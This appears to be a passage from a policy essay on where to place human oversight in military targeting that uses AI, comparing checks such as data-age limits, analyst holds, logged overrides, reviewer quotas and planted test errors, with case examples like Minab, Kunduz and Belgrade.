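A commander who approves a strike usually can't tell when the target file describes the wrong building, so a minimum decision time may not help much. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes at least five seconds. That could be enough to stop a weapon when the operator already understands the scene, but at five seconds each, one person could approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. The reported 20-second reviews of Lavender's suggestions would easily meet the standard.

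Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied how armed forces select targets, argued in 2019 that the debate focuses too much on the person who releases the weapon. Many people, including planners, lawyers and intelligence staff, already share control over a strike. In her view, it makes more sense to ask whether the whole organization has control than whether one pilot does.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose a demanding rule based on a similar idea. An operator would carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage, and a named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each attack. They would also require legal reviews of the software and records of its reasoning.

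Their proposal fits the way targeting works, but it would take a lot of staff time. If reviewers spent half an hour on each of 1,000 targets in each of the four phases from target development to execution, they would need 2,000 hours, or about 167 twelve-hour shifts, and the later reviewers might still be rereading the first reviewer's file. The rule would also miss many bad targets if it covered only those that AI generated. The Minab entry, for example, was apparently years older than the software staff used during the war.

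A rule based on the software's task would avoid that problem. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) separates software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets and from autonomous weapons, because each raises different problems. A wrong translation, a wrong nomination and a missile that changes course need different checks. A fixed building should get the same check whether an analyst or a program nominated it as a target.

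The third option is to concentrate requirements on the target file. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn, in the passage that Aftergood highlighted, that careless target development can have strategic consequences. Correcting an error in the file protects everyone who later relies on it, and staff can often do this before a war begins.

File checks would have been the best chance to catch the mistakes at Belgrade, Minab and Tabqa. At Hawija, they could have led someone to ask how many explosives were in the building. File checks would have done little in Uruzgan, Kunduz, Kabul or Gaza, where people misread a scene or attacked the wrong place within hours. Near Deir ez-Zor, the staff started a deliberate process and then abandoned it. Better files would therefore not be enough, although these cases are not a random sample and can't establish what share of errors each approach would catch.

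The best place for an oversight requirement therefore depends on the kind of strike. For fixed sites, armed forces should put most of the effort into the target file. For urgent strikes, they should put most of it into identifying the target, by getting new information to the crew and letting people with doubts stop the attack. A commander would still approve each strike and judge whether the expected civilian harm was excessive. Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, similarly recommends that AI assist people with judgments about proportionality, military necessity and the rules of engagement without replacing them.

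### Seven measures compared

The costs and weaknesses in the table are estimates, because no armed force appears to have published a trial of these measures in targeting.

| Measure | Error it could catch | Delay and staff | How it could become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory vetting with a maximum data age | A building's use has changed, as at Minab | Little delay if done before a war, but steady work for analysts | Staff renew the date without studying new evidence |
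| A second independent source | Several checks repeat one mistake, as in Belgrade | Minutes to days, and some real targets have only one source | Both reports come from the same original |
| Analysts' power to place a hold | A doubt never reaches the commander, as near Deir ez-Zor | Minutes for most holds, with few extra staff | Nobody dares to use it |
| A logged reason for overriding a warning | A commander accepts old intelligence, as reportedly happened before Minab | A minute or two for each warning | Staff paste one sentence into hundreds of files |
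| A limit on targets per reviewer | A reviewer only skims, as one reportedly did with Lavender | Fewer strikes or more staff | Reviewers leave files open until the time is up |
| Planted test errors | Reviewers have stopped noticing mistakes | Slightly more files to review | The fakes are easy to recognize |
| A protected chance to abort | Civilians arrive, or someone recognizes the target late | Seconds or minutes, and sometimes a different weapon | The person who can abort has nothing new to look at |

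The Joint Chiefs of Staff made vetting optional because the agencies couldn't vet every target. The Joint Chiefs could still require a shorter check for every fixed target, in which an analyst looks for evidence of what the building is used for now. Targets with old, thin or conflicting evidence would then go to full vetting.

This would take few staff if they did it continuously. Suppose a command keeps files on 5,000 fixed sites and must check each one every 90 days. That is about 56 checks a day, which four analysts working eight-hour shifts could handle at half an hour per check. If the command waited until just before a war, it would have to do 2,500 hours of checks at once.

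Under the American method for estimating casualties, if all the photographs of a target are more than 90 days old, the analyst only has to warn the commander. A stricter rule would take the target off the approved list until someone had checked it again. The age limit should vary by target, since a runway rarely changes purpose, while a fighter may use a house for one night.

The age limit should run from the date of the latest evidence about the building's use. Officials revalidated the Minab site without correcting its entry, so a limit based on the latest review might have made the file look current. A photograph from last week would count only if an analyst had examined it for signs of change, such as new entrances or a playground.

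No-strike entries also need regular checks. Regularly checking the addresses of foreign embassies would probably have exposed the error in Belgrade. An age limit on the evidence for the proposed target would not have, because the target was new. The Pentagon's cuts to its civilian-harm program make these checks harder.

A second, independent source helps most when the first could be wrong in a way that nobody can see from the file. It might be a business directory, an intelligence report with a different origin or, for a drone crew, a view from another angle. Armed forces would have to record where each source got its information, because otherwise an analyst could count a database entry and a report copied from it as two sources.

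Requiring confirmation for every target would reduce military advantage somewhat. Suppose 50 of 1,000 targets are wrong. A search for a second source exposes 30 of them but fails to confirm 95 of the 950 real targets. The force has avoided 30 mistakes and delayed or lost 95 lawful strikes. That could be acceptable for warehouses but not for missile launchers, so commanders would need a way to approve an unconfirmed target when waiting was more dangerous than striking.

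A hold would let an analyst stop a strike for a short time by giving a specific reason. The screener who saw children in Uruzgan could have used one, and so could the camera operator who found the right building at Kunduz. A senior officer would have to answer the analyst before lifting the hold. If the target was fixed and nobody answered, the attack would wait, much as attacks did when France withheld consent over Kosovo.

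Troops under fire need an exception, because they could die waiting for a reply. But if claiming self-defense is enough to lift the hold, commanders could use the claim to avoid it. A headquarters could let the attack proceed at once and check later whether the claim was true. It should also review any unit that claims self-defense unusually often, as the American strike cell in Syria reportedly did.

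Analysts won't hold strikes if a mistaken hold damages their careers. Commanders could protect any analyst who gave an honest, specific reason for a hold, even when the target turned out to be real. They would still have to address vague or repeated objections, since an analyst who held every strike would soon have no influence.

Logging an override makes the commander state why the risk is worth taking and gives investigators a record to examine afterward, although it doesn't correct the file. If CNN's sources were right that commanders bypassed warnings before Minab, having to write a reason for each file might have made them look more closely. But if hundreds of files carried the same warning, they might have pasted "operational necessity" into all of them. Banning group overrides would prevent this, though it would also delay or shrink the opening attack.

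Limiting the number of targets per reviewer would keep reviews from getting shorter as the target list grows. Within that limit, it would be better to let reviewers spend longer on doubtful files, because giving every file equal time would waste time on the easy ones.

Planted errors can show whether the time is well spent. Similarly, software in airport scanners adds images of guns or bombs to X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they found them. People are worse at spotting things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 percent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one in 100 did.

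A targeting staff could test its reviewers by inserting files with outdated photographs or wrong coordinates. If reviewers caught 60 out of 100, their true catch rate for that kind of error would probably be between 50 and 70 percent. That would be better evidence than any armed force now publishes. But the test would cover only errors that the testers had thought of, and obvious ones, such as coordinates in the sea, would make reviewers look better than they are.

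The main danger of testing reviewers with fake targets is that one could reach a crew. Staff would need a separate list of the fakes and an automatic block on strike orders against them, and they should test that block before using any fakes. During heavy fighting, it would be safer to test reviewers on copied files outside the live system.

Oversight requirements should preserve a chance to abort after approval, because holds and file checks can't deal with a family that arrives later. Someone needs a current view of the target, a working link to the weapon or crew, and the authority to stop the strike. Meeting these conditions could mean using an aircraft instead of a cruise missile, which may put the crew in danger. Newer Tomahawks can receive instructions in flight, but the link helps only if someone is watching the target.

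Protection means a crew may break off an attack without asking permission or fearing punishment for an honest mistake. When headquarters receive a late warning, such as the hospital's phone call at Kunduz, they should by default stop the attack and check the warning afterward, unless stopping would leave troops exposed.

Wondrasek describes another proposal, by Eli Talbert, to hide the AI's confidence score until an analyst has recorded an initial judgment, and to have different people find targets and authorize strikes. Hiding the score should make the first judgment more independent, although Holbrook's robot experiments suggest this isn't enough by itself.

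Armed forces can also test the software directly. Just Security proposes a pass/fail test of whether targeting algorithms refrain from recommending a strike when a protected emblem is present. Commanders would have to confirm before deployment that a system accounted for local aid groups. These tests would take up none of reviewers' time during a war, but they wouldn't protect an unmarked school.

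### The case for speed and discretion

More oversight doesn't always mean fewer civilian deaths, because delay can kill people too. If a crew finds a loaded rocket launcher and a check takes half an hour, the launcher may fire and drive away before anyone approves the attack. Intelligence can also go out of date during a slow approval, because the enemy may leave a building and civilians may move in.

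Military leaders also worry about an enemy that moves faster. The revised American doctrine reportedly aims to "increase the tempo of operations". Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that rules on military AI must account for what adversaries are developing. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN (via ABC 17 News) that the question is how fast you choose to, "or can afford not to", "run with scissors".

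This argument is strong for missile launchers and troops under attack, but much weaker for a building that has been in a target database for years. Armed forces can check such a building in peacetime without slowing any strikes, as the United States could have done at Minab.

A separate case for letting commanders depart from the rules is that they can see circumstances nobody in Washington anticipated, and are responsible for winning as well as for avoiding civilian harm. Rigid rules sometimes backfire, as when forces in Afghanistan gave up warning shots and more civilians were harmed. Senator Rounds also warned that new technology could make a policy outdated within six months.

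But discretion could also let commanders approve old files without checking them. A reasonable compromise is to make the check the default and let a commander skip it for a stated reason. For example, a commander could strike an unconfirmed launcher because it was about to fire, but would have to explain why a warehouse couldn't wait for a new photograph. Someone outside the unit would need to read a sample of the explanations, preferably during the war.

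Coalitions make such rules harder to apply. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, points out that the United States, Britain and NATO use different wording for human oversight. It offers draft procedures for individual units because formal Australian doctrine doesn't yet provide them. If one country requires a recent photograph and its ally doesn't, the coalition could assign the strike to the ally. Partners would have to agree on what evidence a strike requires before sharing a target list.

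### Would more checkers feel less responsible?

Adding a reviewer can make the others less careful. The political scientist Scott Sagan called this "social shirking" in a 2004 article on nuclear security, where each guard may do less because other guards are there. In targeting, an analyst may pass a doubtful file because a lawyer will see it later, while the lawyer assumes that the analyst has checked the building.

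Suppose one reviewer catches 60 percent of errors. A second reviewer who works independently and is just as careful raises the total to 84 percent. But if having a partner makes both less careful and each catches only 37 percent, together they catch about 60 percent, no more than the first reviewer caught alone. If each catches even less than that, the two together catch fewer errors than the first reviewer did alone.

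A second person may not help. In a flight simulation study published in 2000, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. The result may not apply to targeting staff, and it doesn't show that extra reviewers always fail, but it is a reason to measure how much they help before hiring more.

Giving each person a different question should reduce the problem. One analyst could be responsible for what the building is used for, and another for whether civilians are nearby. Each would sign for their answer and name the evidence behind it. A lawyer who found no evidence about the building's current use could send the file back to the analyst responsible for that question, who would know that nobody else would check the answer.
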